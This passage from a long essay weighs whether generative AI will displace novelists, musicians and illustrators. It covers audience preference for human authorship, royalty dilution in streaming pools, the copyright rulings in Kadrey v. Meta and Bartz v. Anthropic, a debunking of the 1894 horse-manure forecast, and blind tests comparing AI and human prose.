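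The argument from choices has fared worse. In *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, published in The Atlantic, Matteo Wong (2024) replied that nobody can name the ratio of decisions to words at which a text becomes art. He points out that a famous Dada collage was made by dropping strips of paper and pasting them where they fell, and that the French art establishment once ridiculed Manet and Monet for pictures that took less effort than academic realism. The literary critic Henry Oliver (2024) agrees that AI writes bad poetry, but in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong* he objects to the idea that the technology rules out good art. He considers its poor artistic progress still a mystery.

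Chiang has since addressed chance in an interview with Erickson (2025), *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*. His example is Philip K. Dick, who plotted *The Man in the High Castle* by tossing coins and consulting the *I Ching*, an ancient Chinese divination text. The coin tosses prompted Dick's writing, but he still wrote the novel himself, and no faster. This answer works well for Dick but less well for the Dada collage, where gravity largely determined the arrangement.

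Chiang makes an exception for people who put a lot of work into using generative systems. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images to get 20 for an exhibition, and Chiang accepts calling such a person an artist. He doubted that companies would build tools for users like Miller, because most customers want large results from little effort. The tools have since gained some fine control. Suno, for example, lets users edit single words in a lyric. If that continues, Chiang's argument will support people who take trouble over their work, whatever tools they use, and count against those who publish four novels a week.

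Chiang's explanation of why generated prose is bad has also held up only in part. Readers in the blind test by Chakrabarty and colleagues preferred the kind of text he calls derivative. But he says a novel's artistry lies in how its small choices fit its large ones, which a short excerpt can't show.

Haruki Murakami, whose novel *The Tale of KAHO* came out in Japan in July 2026, does not fear AI. He told Kyodo News that AI takes in everything that has happened so far and draws analogies from it. The novelist's role is "to drag in something new that suddenly flashes into your mind," according to Oman Observer's *Murakami says his novels are 'different' from AI literature* (2026). Characters turn up suddenly when he is deep in a story, and he thinks AI probably can't do that. Salman Rushdie similarly said that summer that AI "has no capacity for originality," according to ThePrint's *Why author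 Salman Rushdie isn't afraid of AI* (2026).

Murakami is on Chiang's side but describes writing differently. Chiang's writer makes choices, consciously or unconsciously, while Murakami has no plan and finds that "strange things happen very naturally," as he put it in The Star's *Acclaimed Japanese author Haruki Murakami isn't afraid of the dark* (2026). This weakens his case, because a writer who doesn't know where his ideas come from can't rule out that they are rearrangements of what he has read. His claim may also apply only to writers like him. Many readers want another book much like the last one they enjoyed, and a machine that works by analogy could serve them well.

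If Chiang and Murakami are right about quality, machines won't match good human work, even in blind tests, at least where originality counts. The argument from communication doesn't depend on their being right. In the interview with Erickson, Chiang asks his audience to imagine a machine that makes a deeply moving image at every press of a button. He says nobody could react with rapture to every image, because knowing that one can press the button again makes each image seem disposable. He concludes that the value of art is "not solely inherent to the object."

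The thought experiment is flawed because anyone would tire of a thousand masterpieces an hour, even if Picasso had painted them all. In a fairer version, the viewer would see a single image, and Chiang's conclusion would depend on whether she knew about the button. If she didn't, she might be as moved as she would be by a painting. The argument from communication therefore has the same weakness as the argument from origin, because an audience can believe somebody is speaking to it when nobody is. The desire for communication doesn't protect human work from machines that match its quality or win blind tests, but it might keep people from knowingly giving most of their reading and viewing time to machines.

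### Reading what other people read

Dozens of fans queued at Tokyo bookstores for the midnight release of Murakami's novel, according to the Oman Observer. They presumably came because he had written it, and some may have wanted to read it at the same time as everyone else. A machine that writes a different novel for every customer can't offer that shared experience, because people can't recommend a book to each other or argue about its ending if no two of them have read the same one.

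The novelist Satoshi Ogawa thinks people also pay for the story around a work. Ogawa argues in *What Can Humans Still Do in the Age of AI?* that generative AI can make the work but can't supply a human author's years, failures and wrong turns, which are what move an audience. Readers can follow an author's life together, from one book to the next.

The reader in the earlier example values a human author at $3, so she buys a $1 generated novel instead of an equally enjoyable $6 human one. Suppose she also values talking about the human novel with friends who have read it at $3. It is now worth $6 more to her than the generated one, which exceeds the $5 price difference, so she buys it. But if her friends are all reading a generated bestseller, the $3 adds to that book's value instead, and she has even less reason to buy the human novel. The pleasure of sharing favors whatever is already popular,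 which is mostly human work for now, though that could change.

Ogawa's argument favors human work more directly, but a machine may be able to gather a following too. In November 2025, a song by Xania Monet, an AI-generated singer, reached number 30 on Billboard's Adult R&B Airplay chart, according to The Tribune's *Human artistry is threatened by the increase in generative artificial intelligence*. A year earlier, a portrait of Alan Turing by Ai-Da, a robot that makes art, sold at auction for $1.08 million. People have also long been devoted to fictional characters, such as Sherlock Holmes.

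A defender of human work can answer that an airplay chart counts radio plays rather than fans, and that the first robot painter attracts a curiosity that the fiftieth won't. Ai-Da's story also came from the people who built the robot. But if people can sell a machine's pictures by inventing an interesting story about it, then stories of human struggle aren't the only ones that sell art. Machines have more trouble attracting the kind of following that chess players have, because it depends on someone who can lose.

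The argument from sharing rules out a future in which most of what people read or watch is made privately for each of them, but not one in which most of what they share is machine-made. The desire to share also protects the incomes of famous authors and performers better than those of beginners, who have no following yet.

### Spending on what machines can't multiply

In *What will be scarce?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas expects that if AI can make most things cheaply, people will spend a growing share of their money on the "relational sector", his term for goods and services whose value depends partly on a human having provided them. He argues that something similar happened with food. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, though Americans eat more than they did then. Machines made food cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent the savings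 on other things. Imas cites research in which rising incomes account for over three-quarters of such shifts and changes in relative prices for only about a quarter. He expects people who grow richer because of AI to want what AI can't provide, including status and exclusivity.

Imas also ran an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. Bids for a human-made print were 44% higher when it was the only copy than when it was one of many. For an AI-generated print, they were 21% higher. Imas thinks buyers see anything made with AI as reproducible, however few copies exist. This is better evidence than estimates of imaginary prices, because people were bidding. The effect of exclusivity helps printmakers more than novelists, though, since novels normally sell in as many copies as people want.

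Live performance is the clearest case of a scarce good in the arts. Adam Ozimek, chief economist of the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington research organization, notes that people can hear recordings of the greatest musicians for almost nothing but still pay to hear bad bands in bars. EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* (2026) reports that over 200,000 Americans work as musicians or composers, more than at any time since 1850. A reader replied below the essay that the US population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900, and the number of musicians only two and a half times. That means the number of musicians per person has fallen by almost half since 1900.

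The main objection is that a scarce good may support only a few people. The economist Philip Trammell makes it at length in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He grants that people would probably always pay more to watch humans play football than to watch robots play. But even after centuries in which people became vastly richer, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of US GDP, and their wages less than 0.6%. Even if human work kept a noticeable share of the economy, a few top entertainers might receive most of it.

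Trammell gives two reasons why the share might shrink. First, a concert or a novel takes up an evening that could go to something else, and if machines make the alternatives good enough, people may turn down human work even when it's free. Second, inventors keep adding new products. Coca-Cola Original had more than half of US soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth today. Companies drew away some of its customers without copying Coke exactly, by inventing other drinks those customers preferred. Human novels could likewise keep loyal readers but get a shrinking share of everyone's attention.

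Imas replies that his claim is narrower. He accepts that total wages may fall as a share of the economy and maintains only that spending and jobs will move toward work where human presence matters. He also says that such work includes much more than the arts. Education, care, hospitality and similar fields employ nearly 50 million Americans.

This is a fair answer about the economy, but it offers little comfort to artists, who could lose their livelihoods while nurses and teachers prosper. The argument from scarcity could hold even if machines matched human quality, won blind tests and supplied most of what people read, watch and hear. It counts only against the claim that nobody will be able to earn a living from creative work, and it is strongest for people who can sell their presence. Although Imas counts the arts as part of the relational sector, his list of its durable jobs includes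 live performers, nurses, personal chefs and craft brewers, but not novelists.

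## The case that human work will survive but earn less

Novelists, musicians and illustrators could keep their audiences and still earn less, because many cheap works would compete for the same time and money. This is called *dilution*, a fall in the average work's sales or income when the number of works grows faster than audience spending.

### How dilution works

When generative systems make works cheap to produce, people release many more of them, but audiences have no more time for them than before. A household that pays $11 a month for music won't pay $110 just because there are ten times as many songs. The same money is divided among more works, so the average work earns less.

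Human creators lose income only if some spending moves away from them. That happens when a reader buys a generated thriller instead of a human one, or never sees the human one because a hundred others pushed it off the results page. Generated books don't have to be better to take sales. Suppose readers pick unfamiliar thrillers almost at random, by cover and blurb, and generated books grow from none of the listings to a third. Even if readers are only half as likely to pick any given generated book as a human one, generated books will take a fifth of sales.

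Dilution is a weaker claim than replacement because it requires only that some people sometimes choose generated work, knowingly or not. Replacement requires most people to care little about human authorship most of the time.

### Two ways to divide a subscription

Dilution works differently when customers pay a flat fee. Music services have traditionally put part of their subscription revenue into a pool and divided it by share of plays:

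*a singer's payment = pool × (her plays ÷ all plays)*

If a music streaming service has 1,000 subscribers who each pay $10 a month, and it keeps 30%, it puts $7,000 into the pool for artists. If subscribers play a million tracks a month, each play earns 0.7 cents, and a singer with 10,000 plays gets $70. Suppose some subscribers then start leaving generated rain sounds on overnight, which adds 250,000 plays a month. The pool is still $7,000, so each play now earns 0.56 cents, and the singer gets $56, which is 20% less, even though she has kept all her listeners.

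She would lose the same amount if generated tracks replaced a fifth of all listening, including a fifth of her plays, because she would then have 8,000 plays at 0.7 cents each, or $56. But if the rain sounds attracted 250 new subscribers, the pool would grow to $8,750 and she would earn $70 again.

Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's book subscription, pays authors for each page that subscribers read, out of a fund whose size Amazon sets every month. Subscribers have limited time to read, so generated books are more likely to replace pages read in other books than to add to the total. A reader who gives up on a bad generated novel after 60 pages has still earned its publisher 60 pages' worth of the fund, whereas a reader who samples a bad book in an ordinary shop and puts it back costs other authors nothing.

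Streaming services can protect their royalty pools. Deezer leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations partly for this reason, and it pays nothing for fraudulent streams, according to Wendel (2026) in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*.

### Who loses

In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in the Northern District of California, considered which writers would lose most to AI-generated books. He doubted that such books would take many sales from Agatha Christie, because her buyers want books by her. He thought Robert Caro's famous biography of Lyndon Johnson would probably be safe too, but not lesser-known Johnson biographies, and he expected typical romance and spy novels to lose sales.

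That seems right for books people buy one at a time, but fame protects artists less when they are paid from a shared pool. Every play in the example lost a fifth of its value, whether the singer was a star or a beginner. A star can make up some of the loss from concerts and has more power to negotiate.

Composers in the middle of the profession have fewer ways to make up for lost work. Many write music that audiences barely notice, such as background music for television programs or shops, and nobody follows them by name. If they lose this work, they may also have to stop writing the songs it paid for.

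Chhabria worried that AI-generated books could keep beginners, including "the next Agatha Christie", from being noticed or from selling enough to keep writing. This loss is hard to measure because surveys of published novelists' incomes leave out writers who gave up before publishing. But AI tools also let beginners make films they could never have afforded, so some newcomers to film may gain more than they lose.

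### The forecast that music creators will lose a quarter

The best-known estimate of these losses comes from CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other authors. Its *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (December 2024) reported that generative AI put 24% of creators' revenue in music and 21% in film and television at risk by 2028, based on research CISAC had commissioned from a consulting firm.

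PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024) estimated royalty losses from generative AI. It split the royalties that collecting societies gathered in 2023 into segments such as streaming and background music, then projected each segment to 2028 from past trends, as if generative AI didn't exist. For each segment, it assumed a "cannibalisation rate", the share of royalties that fully AI-generated music would take. The projected losses in music totalled €10 billion over five years, including €4 billion in 2028 alone.

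The 24% is therefore a weighted average of assumed rates. The consultants based their assumptions on market data, workshops with CISAC members, and about 50 interviews in the summer of 2024 with creators, publishers, streaming services, technology companies and others. They then checked the assumptions with CISAC's staff and the collecting societies, whose members stand to lose the money. CISAC says it commissioned the study "to show the enormous value that copyright works bring to Gen AI companies," and uses the results to urge governments to act. PMP Strategy calls its view independent but doesn't guarantee the conclusions. This doesn't make the forecast wrong, but I expect the assumptions to err on the high side.

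The music forecast compares songwriters' royalties with what they would have collected without AI. If royalties would otherwise have grown by a third between 2023 and 2028, a 24% loss would leave songwriters collecting about what they did in 2023. That is a real loss, but a headline such as Slashdot's *Music Sector Workers Will Lose Nearly a Quarter of Their Income* (2024) suggests that their pay will drop by a quarter from its present level. The forecast also covers only royalties that pass through collecting societies, so it leaves out ticket sales and teaching.

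The ranking of segments may be the more useful part of the forecast. The consultants expected generated music to account for about 20% of streaming platforms' revenue by 2028 and about 60% of the revenue of music libraries, which sell ready-made tracks for films, advertisements and shops. That fits the idea that dilution does the most harm where nobody cares who the composer is. Generated music made up 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer in 2026, far below 20%, although Deezer holds such tracks back and the forecast is for 2028.

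### Market dilution in court

The economic idea became a legal argument in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Meta argued that this was fair use. US courts weigh four factors to decide fair use, and the most important is usually how the copying affects the market for the original.

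Chhabria considered three ways training might harm that market. Llama might reproduce the authors' books, but neither side's expert could get it to produce more than 50 words from any of them. The authors might lose license fees from AI companies, but he called that argument circular, because every copyright owner loses a fee whenever somebody copies without paying. He took the third possibility much more seriously, that the model would help people flood the market with competing books that copied nobody's text. Meta argued that such competition doesn't count, and he answered that "indirect substitution is still substitution." If someone buys a machine-written romance novel instead of one by a person, the human writer loses a sale. He wrote that earlier cases had mostly compared one original with one later work, whereas this technology could produce millions of competing works.

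He nevertheless ruled for Meta on June 25, 2025, because the authors had barely raised the point. They hadn't mentioned dilution in their complaint, and Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on their sales shortly after Llama 3 came out. Chhabria said they would have needed to show that Llama could write such books, that those books competed with their own, how many sales they lost as a result, and how all this would differ if Meta couldn't copy the books.

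The last requirement is hard to meet because a model trained only on out-of-copyright books might also flood the market. A court following Chhabria would therefore count only the extra harm from training on protected books. PMP Strategy compared 2028 with a world without generative AI, so its 24% figure, even if exactly right, would include losses that such a court would have to leave out.

Other judges may not follow Chhabria. Two days earlier, William Alsup, a judge in the same district, had rejected the idea in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, as Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule* describes. Alsup compared the complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well, which also creates competitors. Chhabria thought the analogy didn't fit because no schoolchild can produce countless books in a fraction of the usual time. Anthropic settled the case for $1.5 billion that September, as the law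 professor Jorge Contreras (2026) notes in a summary of the rulings, so no appeals court reviewed Alsup's reasoning.

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use. It rejected the fair use defense of Ross Intelligence, a startup that had trained a legal research tool on summaries from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service, according to Madigan (2026) in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Madigan writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. His title may be too confident, because the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports. Before the argument, Jahner (2026) also pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross competed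 directly with Westlaw and that the summaries were less creative than novels.

In October, a California judge hearing music publishers' claims against Anthropic over song lyrics suggested that AI "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*), but at a later hearing she called the company's arguments "slippery" (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

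A larger test is pending in New York, where newspapers and authors, among them George R.R. Martin, are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. Outside groups have filed 56 briefs, at least 44 of which discuss dilution, according to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026). Entertainment unions quoted an early OpenAI employee who predicted that genre novelists would worry more about being replaced on Amazon as the models improved. The Authors Alliance, for which Kang writes, calls dilution "ordinary competition," and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argues that the author of *Bridgerton* has no right to keep rival romances off the market. Both arguments concern what copyright forbids, so one can accept them and still expect novelists to earn less.

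Chhabria expects companies that lose lawsuits brought by authors to buy licenses and carry on, so authors would get some compensation but generated books would keep coming. Mass Law Blog objects to penalizing a technology for "making art easier" and suggests that any remedy should come from legislation, such as collective licensing.

### Whether more works can mean more spending

The main economic reply is that new works can enlarge a market. Cheap tools may produce stories for tastes that publishers never served, and people who had stopped reading may start again. Even if authors lose, readers may gain from lower prices and more variety. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) report dilution among self-published novels on Amazon, but they acknowledge these possibilities and call the net effect on welfare unclear.

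The reply seems stronger for film, where high costs have kept many projects from being made, than for music. Streaming services were already receiving about a million new songs a week when PMP Strategy did its study, so few people were probably holding off on subscribing for lack of choice. But that abundance also weakens the dilution argument, since most of the extra songs may go unheard and so draw no royalties from the pool.

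A fall in average income per novel doesn't show whether human novels are earning less. Suppose 100 human novels earn $1,000 each, and then 100 generated novels appear and earn $100 each. If the human novels still earn $1,000 each, the average falls to $550, but nobody has lost anything and readers are spending $10,000 more. If the human novels now earn $900 each, the average falls to a similar $500, but total spending hasn't changed and all the money spent on generated novels used to go to human ones.

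Finding out whether generated books reduce sales of human-written ones requires sales figures for human works alone, measured over the same number of days after release, and a comparison between genres with many generated books and genres with few. Even then, tastes may have shifted for other reasons. Individual purchase histories would be better evidence, because they would show whether people who start buying generated novels buy fewer human-written ones or simply buy more books.

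An experiment would provide even better evidence. A streaming service could hide AI-generated tracks from a random tenth of its subscribers and see whether they played more human music, or listened less and canceled more often. Deezer plans to let users remove fully AI-generated tracks from their search results before the end of 2026, but the people who do so will mostly be those who dislike such music, so their habits will be poor evidence of how other listeners would behave.

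## The case that such forecasts fail, and the horse-manure story

People who dismiss the prediction that AI will make human creative work obsolete point to the record of similar forecasts. Confident people have often announced what a new machine would do to the world, and many of those announcements now look silly. On this view, the latest prediction deserves little weight, however good the generated novels are. The argument doesn't depend on a view about royalties or how much readers value a human author.

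### The argument from past failure

The stronger form of this argument explains why the forecasts fail. The historian Stephen Davies set it out in *The Great Horse-Manure Crisis of 1894* (2004), a short article for the Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market organization. Davies argues that prophets of doom extend a current trend for decades and assume that everything else will stay the same. In his account, a worsening problem raises prices, which gives people a profit incentive to solve it, and the trend stops.

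This objection is a serious one for the arts. Someone who extends the recent improvement in AI-generated novels to 2040 may be assuming that writers, readers and companies won't change their behavior, but they have already started to react, for instance with logos for human-written books and filters on AI music. Writers may also invent kinds of book that nobody has thought of yet. A forecast that leaves out these changes will probably be wrong somewhere.

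Extrapolation can go wrong in either direction, though, as Davies's own examples show. In the 1930s, many people predicted that Western populations would go into terminal decline, about a decade before the baby boom. Davies also mentions a nineteenth-century editor who forecast that every American town would have a telephone by 1950, a prediction now ridiculed as far too modest. If forecasters underrate machines as well as overrate them, their poor record is no reason to think novelists are safe. A forecast that most novelists' incomes will hold up until 2050 is also an extrapolation from the present.

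The poor record of these forecasts does not mean the risk is zero. Even if only one in ten came true, a student deciding whether to train as an illustrator would have reason to take the risk of entering a dying trade seriously, since people insure their houses against much smaller risks.

### Where the nine feet came from

People who distrust forecasts often cite Davies's main example. In his telling, the big cities of the 1890s depended on horses and were filling up with manure. In 1894 a writer in The Times of London estimated that in fifty years every street in the city would be under nine feet of it. In 1898 the first international urban-planning conference met in New York and broke up after three days instead of ten because none of the delegates could see a solution. The crisis ended when motor vehicles arrived.

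New York's manure problem was real. According to *From Horse Power to Horsepower* (Morris, 2007), New York and Brooklyn had at least 150,000 horses in 1880, which produced three to four million pounds of manure a day. Heaps in the city's vacant lots sometimes reached forty or even sixty feet high.

Davies gives references for his horse figures but none for the conference or the Times article that supposedly contained the forecast, and nobody has found the article since. In January 2018 The Times rejected the attribution in a column by Rose Wild, headed "We were buried in fake news as long ago as 1894." The paper had run a piece on June 8, 1894 that complained about dust and mud in the streets, but it predicted no crisis. *Crisis of 1894* (2020), on the personal website The Attic of Gallimaufry, traced the tale independently and found no mention of any panic over manure before Davies's article.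 The site's owner also objects to the Times headline, because the fake news dates from 2004. That private search alone proves little, but The Times also denies having printed the forecast.

The prediction became a direct quotation as people repeated it. Davies had only paraphrased what "one writer" estimated. Historic UK's *The Great Horse Manure Crisis of 1894* and the Hoover Institution's *My Kingdom For A Renewable Energy Source* both put the sentence in quotation marks and credit it to the newspaper. The University of Bath's *Horse manure will bury London 9 feet deep by 1950* (2017) uses the prediction as its headline. Morris also gives the year as 1950, though fifty years from 1894 is 1944.

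Morris also mentions an unnamed forecaster in New York who expected manure to reach Manhattan's third-story windows by 1930. Davies's article doesn't include this prediction, so Morris must have had another source. If someone identified the forecaster, skeptics might have a real failed forecast to cite.

As for the conference, The Attic of Gallimaufry notes that contemporary accounts mention a planning meeting at about that time, so one probably took place. Nobody has produced its minutes, so there is no evidence that manure was on the agenda, let alone that it made the delegates leave. The design site 99% Invisible now concedes, in a note under its article *The Big Crapple*, that some details of the crisis and the conference are unsubstantiated, but the article still dates the founding of a Harvard school by "the NYC conference."

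Davies wrote that prophets of doom rely on their audience not to check the record, but hardly anyone checked his own account of the horse-manure forecast. Nobody has shown that anyone made that forecast, which matters because the argument from past failure depends on counting failed forecasts. There is also reason to be cautious about other anecdotes of this kind, because people retell forecasts that failed comically and rarely retell dull ones that came true.

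### Whether the sum works

A forecast that nobody made can still be a sound piece of arithmetic. The usual starting point is 50,000 London horses producing 570,000 kilograms of manure a day, the figure in Utrecht University's *The Great Manure Crisis*. That is about 11 kilograms a horse, well within the range Davies gives. Over fifty years it comes to

*570 tonnes × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 10.4 million tonnes.*

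If a cubic meter of manure weighs a tonne, this would cover about 3.8 square kilometers to a depth of nine feet.

London had far more street than that. In 1851 Henry Mayhew's survey *London Labour and the London Poor* counted 1,755 miles of it and used a width of ten yards to estimate the cost of the granite-paved part. If every street was that wide, the streets covered about 26 square kilometers, and the manure would bury a seventh of them nine feet deep or all of them about 16 inches deep. By 1878 the city had grown, and *Old and New London* put the length of its streets at about 2,500 miles. At the same width, they would cover 37 square kilometers and the manure would be 11 inches deep.

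But the 50,000 horses were only those that pulled public transport, as the London Transport Museum's *Public transport in Victorian London* shows. Atkins estimates in *The 'Charmed Circle'* that London had about 200,000 horses in 1893, which produced 2.1 million tons of manure a year, including stable straw. He assumes that a working horse left about half its droppings on the road. The table shows how deep the manure would lie after fifty years under each assumption.

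| Manure counted | Total over fifty years | Depth on 1,755 miles of street | Depth on 2,500 miles of street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-transport horses only | 10 million tonnes | 1.3 feet | 0.9 feet |
| All horses, road droppings only | 47 million tonnes | 6 feet | 4 feet |
| All horses, with stable manure and straw | 108 million tonnes | 14 feet | 10 feet |

So nine feet is a plausible result if one counts every horse and adds the manure from the stables to what fell on the road. The forecast is bad because it assumes that for fifty years nobody would take any manure away and none of it would rot or wash off.

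Londoners had been carting horse manure out of the city for generations. Atkins describes a surrounding belt of market gardens and hay meadows that relied on the city's dung, much of it delivered by barge. In 1862 one waterway, the Lea Navigation, carried 120,000 tons. Later in the century the price fell. Between 1800 and 1893 London's output of animal manure rose about fivefold, while the land under vegetables in the two nearest counties grew only from 10,000 acres to about 14,000, and farmers had begun to buy guano and chemical fertilizer. The manure of one omnibus horse earned its owner 14 shillings a year in the 1850s but only one or two in the 1890s. By 1893 some owners were paying to have it removed.

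That is an expensive nuisance, but one a city can deal with by spending money. New York did so in the 1890s, when Colonel George Waring reorganized its street sweeping. Morris credits him with a tremendous improvement that other American cities copied, and this was before cars were common.

### What happened to the horses

Cleaner streets made the manure bearable, but the problem ended only because other vehicles replaced the horses. Electric streetcars took over much of the passenger traffic, and cars followed. Americans bought 4,192 cars in 1900 and 356,000 in 1912, when New York traffic counts first showed more cars than horses. Morris stresses that horses lost their work one function at a time. The last was hauling freight, in the 1920s.

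Until then, machines had mostly made more work for horses. Railroads needed horses to collect and deliver goods at both ends of the line, and railroad companies tended to own the largest urban fleets. In ten major American cities, the number of teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons, rose 328% between 1870 and 1900, while the population rose 105%. In 1890, a prediction that horses would disappear would have seemed to ignore decades of evidence that steam power increased the demand for them. That changed when trucks could make the whole journey, including the local trips at each end. AI-assisted work resembles the railroad because people still do part of the job, while fully AI-generated work is closer to the truck.

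Some people at the time did predict that motor vehicles would replace horses. In January 1896 the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera expected cars to transform people's habits and rid the streets of manure. *London's 110,000 Horses*, published in the British trade journal Commercial Motor in 1910, estimated that the number of horses in the county had fallen by more than 75% in four or five years, from a widely quoted 450,000. The journal expected the number to fall by another three-quarters, to some 26,000, by the end of 1915.

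That journal promoted motor vehicles, so its numbers need the same caution as an AI company's. The old figure of 450,000 is more than twice Atkins's estimate of 200,000 for 1893. Starting from his estimate, the fall to 110,000 would be 45%. The date was probably too early as well. In August 1939 a minister told the House of Lords that Greater London had about 33,500 horses, an estimate based on a 1934 census, according to Hansard (1939), the official record of Parliament. Greater London is larger than the county, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable, but London evidently still had many horses long after 1915.

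The journal was right about the direction, however. Horse-drawn vehicles made up 8.2% of the traffic counted in London in 1927 and 2.2% in 1937. They lasted longest in local deliveries. Railway companies in inner London moved 58% of their road freight by horse in 1932 and 33% in 1937, when they found it increasingly hard to justify replacing the rest. A prediction in 1910 that London would still have working horses in 1930 would have been correct, but it would have been poor advice to a young man thinking of becoming a carter.

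### Leontief's comparison

In the early 1980s the Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses. Tractors had first reduced and then ended the role of horses in farming, and he expected machines to do much the same to the role of people as the most important factor in production.

The comparison is grim because horses lost their work without getting worse at it. A draft horse in 1920 could pull as much as one in 1890. But a city horse ate about 1.4 tons of oats and 2.4 tons of hay a year, according to an estimate Morris cites, and it needed a stable on expensive land. Once a truck could do the same work for less, an owner had no reason to keep the horse. A novelist can likewise write as well as ever and still have to stop if publishers can get work that readers accept for much less than she needs to live on.

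Economists usually reply that people differ from horses in important ways. Horses could provide only physical strength, but people who lose one job can learn another. People are also customers, and many own shares in the companies that build the machines. They can vote for taxes, benefits or limits on what machines may do. And people want some things specifically from other people, as Imas argues about the relational sector.

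This is a good answer to the fear that there will be no work for anyone, but, like Imas's forecast, it is compatible with artists losing their trade while other workers prosper. Artists might get more direct help by voting for labeling laws or compulsory licenses, but they are a small part of the electorate, and many other voters like cheap entertainment.

The remaining difference, that people want some things to come from other people, matters most for art. Nobody bought coal because a horse had pulled it, but many readers do care that a person wrote their novel, although how much they will pay for that is uncertain. Some people also wanted a horse and not just transport, so Commercial Motor assumed that London would always keep an "irreducible minimum" of horses for riding and pleasure. If audiences care only about the novel, as Londoners cared only about getting their freight delivered,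 only a small minimum of human writers will remain. If they want a human author the way riders want a horse, most writers could survive.

### Which forecasts the story counts against

The imaginary writer in The Times went wrong by assuming that horses would not be replaced. People who use the story to dismiss the forecast that AI will displace artists are therefore citing a case in which a machine did displace the animals that had done the work.

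Davies argues that horse-drawn transport became steadily more expensive, which gave inventors a strong incentive to find an alternative. In publishing and film, human labor is the expensive part, and AI startups are already looking for an alternative to it. If people reliably find substitutes for whatever becomes expensive, as FEE wants its readers to conclude, their inventiveness gives writers and actors more reason to worry.

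The story supports the narrow point that a long history of machines creating work for somebody doesn't guarantee that the next machine will. It isn't good evidence that AI will replace artists, because it is a single case and customers for cabs and freight mostly cared about price and speed.

The story works better against a different forecast about AI, that generated books and songs will bury the human ones. Deezer would have about 1.6 billion more fully AI-generated tracks in fifty years if uploads continued at nearly 90,000 a day and none were removed. Like the forecast of nine feet of manure, this assumes that nobody will clear anything away, but Deezer could delete the tracks that nobody plays.

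To argue from history against displacement, skeptics need a different kind of example, one in which a machine could do the whole job for less and people kept paying humans anyway. Chess is one, though its players sell a contest rather than a product.

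## Which work people prefer when they do not know who made it

A machine can do a novelist's or songwriter's whole job only if people like what it makes. Blind tests measure this by hiding who made each work. Machines now win many of these tests for short prose, though the results depend a good deal on who the judges are and which human writers are included. The most detailed test, by Chakrabarty and colleagues, compared language models with writers from top graduate programs.

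### Fifty authors and their imitators

The researchers chose one passage by each of 50 admired authors, including Virginia Woolf, Stephen King and Han Kang. They asked 28 writers, nearly all from American master's programs in creative writing, to write their own version of a passage in its author's style, in up to 450 words. For each passage, the writers received a summary of what happens, 20 samples of the author's work and notes on the author's style. They earned $75 a passage and could take as long as they liked. Three writers imitated each author.

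Three AI models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, got the same instructions. For 30 of the authors, all living, the researchers also fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o per author. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into passages, had a model summarize each passage, and trained the copy to turn the summaries back into the author's prose. They left the test passage out of the training.

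Each comparison paired a human version with a machine version, unsigned and in random order. Three of the 28 writers judged each pair, never their own work, and so did about 20 general readers from a pool of 516 college graduates in the United States and Britain. In one task, readers picked the better-written version. In the other, they also saw the author's original and picked the version closer to it in style. The two tasks produced 10,920 judgments. The table shows how often readers picked the machine's version.

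| Machine version | Better written (trained writers) | Better written (general readers) | Closer in style (trained writers) | Closer in style (general readers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 19% | 62% | 32% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructions only | 43% | 60% | 38% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, instructions only | 19% | 50% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on the author | 58% | 70% | 74% | 80% |

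General readers liked what GPT-4o wrote from instructions alone, but trained writers thought the human version was better written four times out of five. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred GPT-4o's version. The trained writers chose it for quality 58% of the time, a modest lead with a margin of error of about six points either way. One might have expected them to prefer the human versions, since those were written by people with much the same training as themselves.

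Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report higher figures for the same 28 judges. When the models had only instructions, the experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases, whereas the table implies about 73%. The paper's figure is probably higher because it counts pairs, each decided by a majority of three experts, while the table counts single votes. Taking the majority makes any preference look stronger.

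### What an odds ratio of 8 means

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their main results as *odds ratios*, which look more dramatic than the percentages. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the machine's version wins 60 comparisons out of 100, its odds of winning are 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. The human version's odds are 40 ÷ 60, or about 0.67. The odds ratio is the first number divided by the second, which is 2.25. Since one version wins whenever the other loses, this always equals the machine's odds squared:

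*odds ratio = (machine's wins ÷ machine's losses)²*

The square root of the odds ratio gives the machine's wins per loss, which can be converted to a win rate. For the quality of the fine-tuned versions, the trained writers' odds ratio was 1.87, which works out to 1.37 wins per loss, or a win rate of about 58%. The general readers' odds ratio was 5.42, which works out to 2.33 wins per loss, or 70%.

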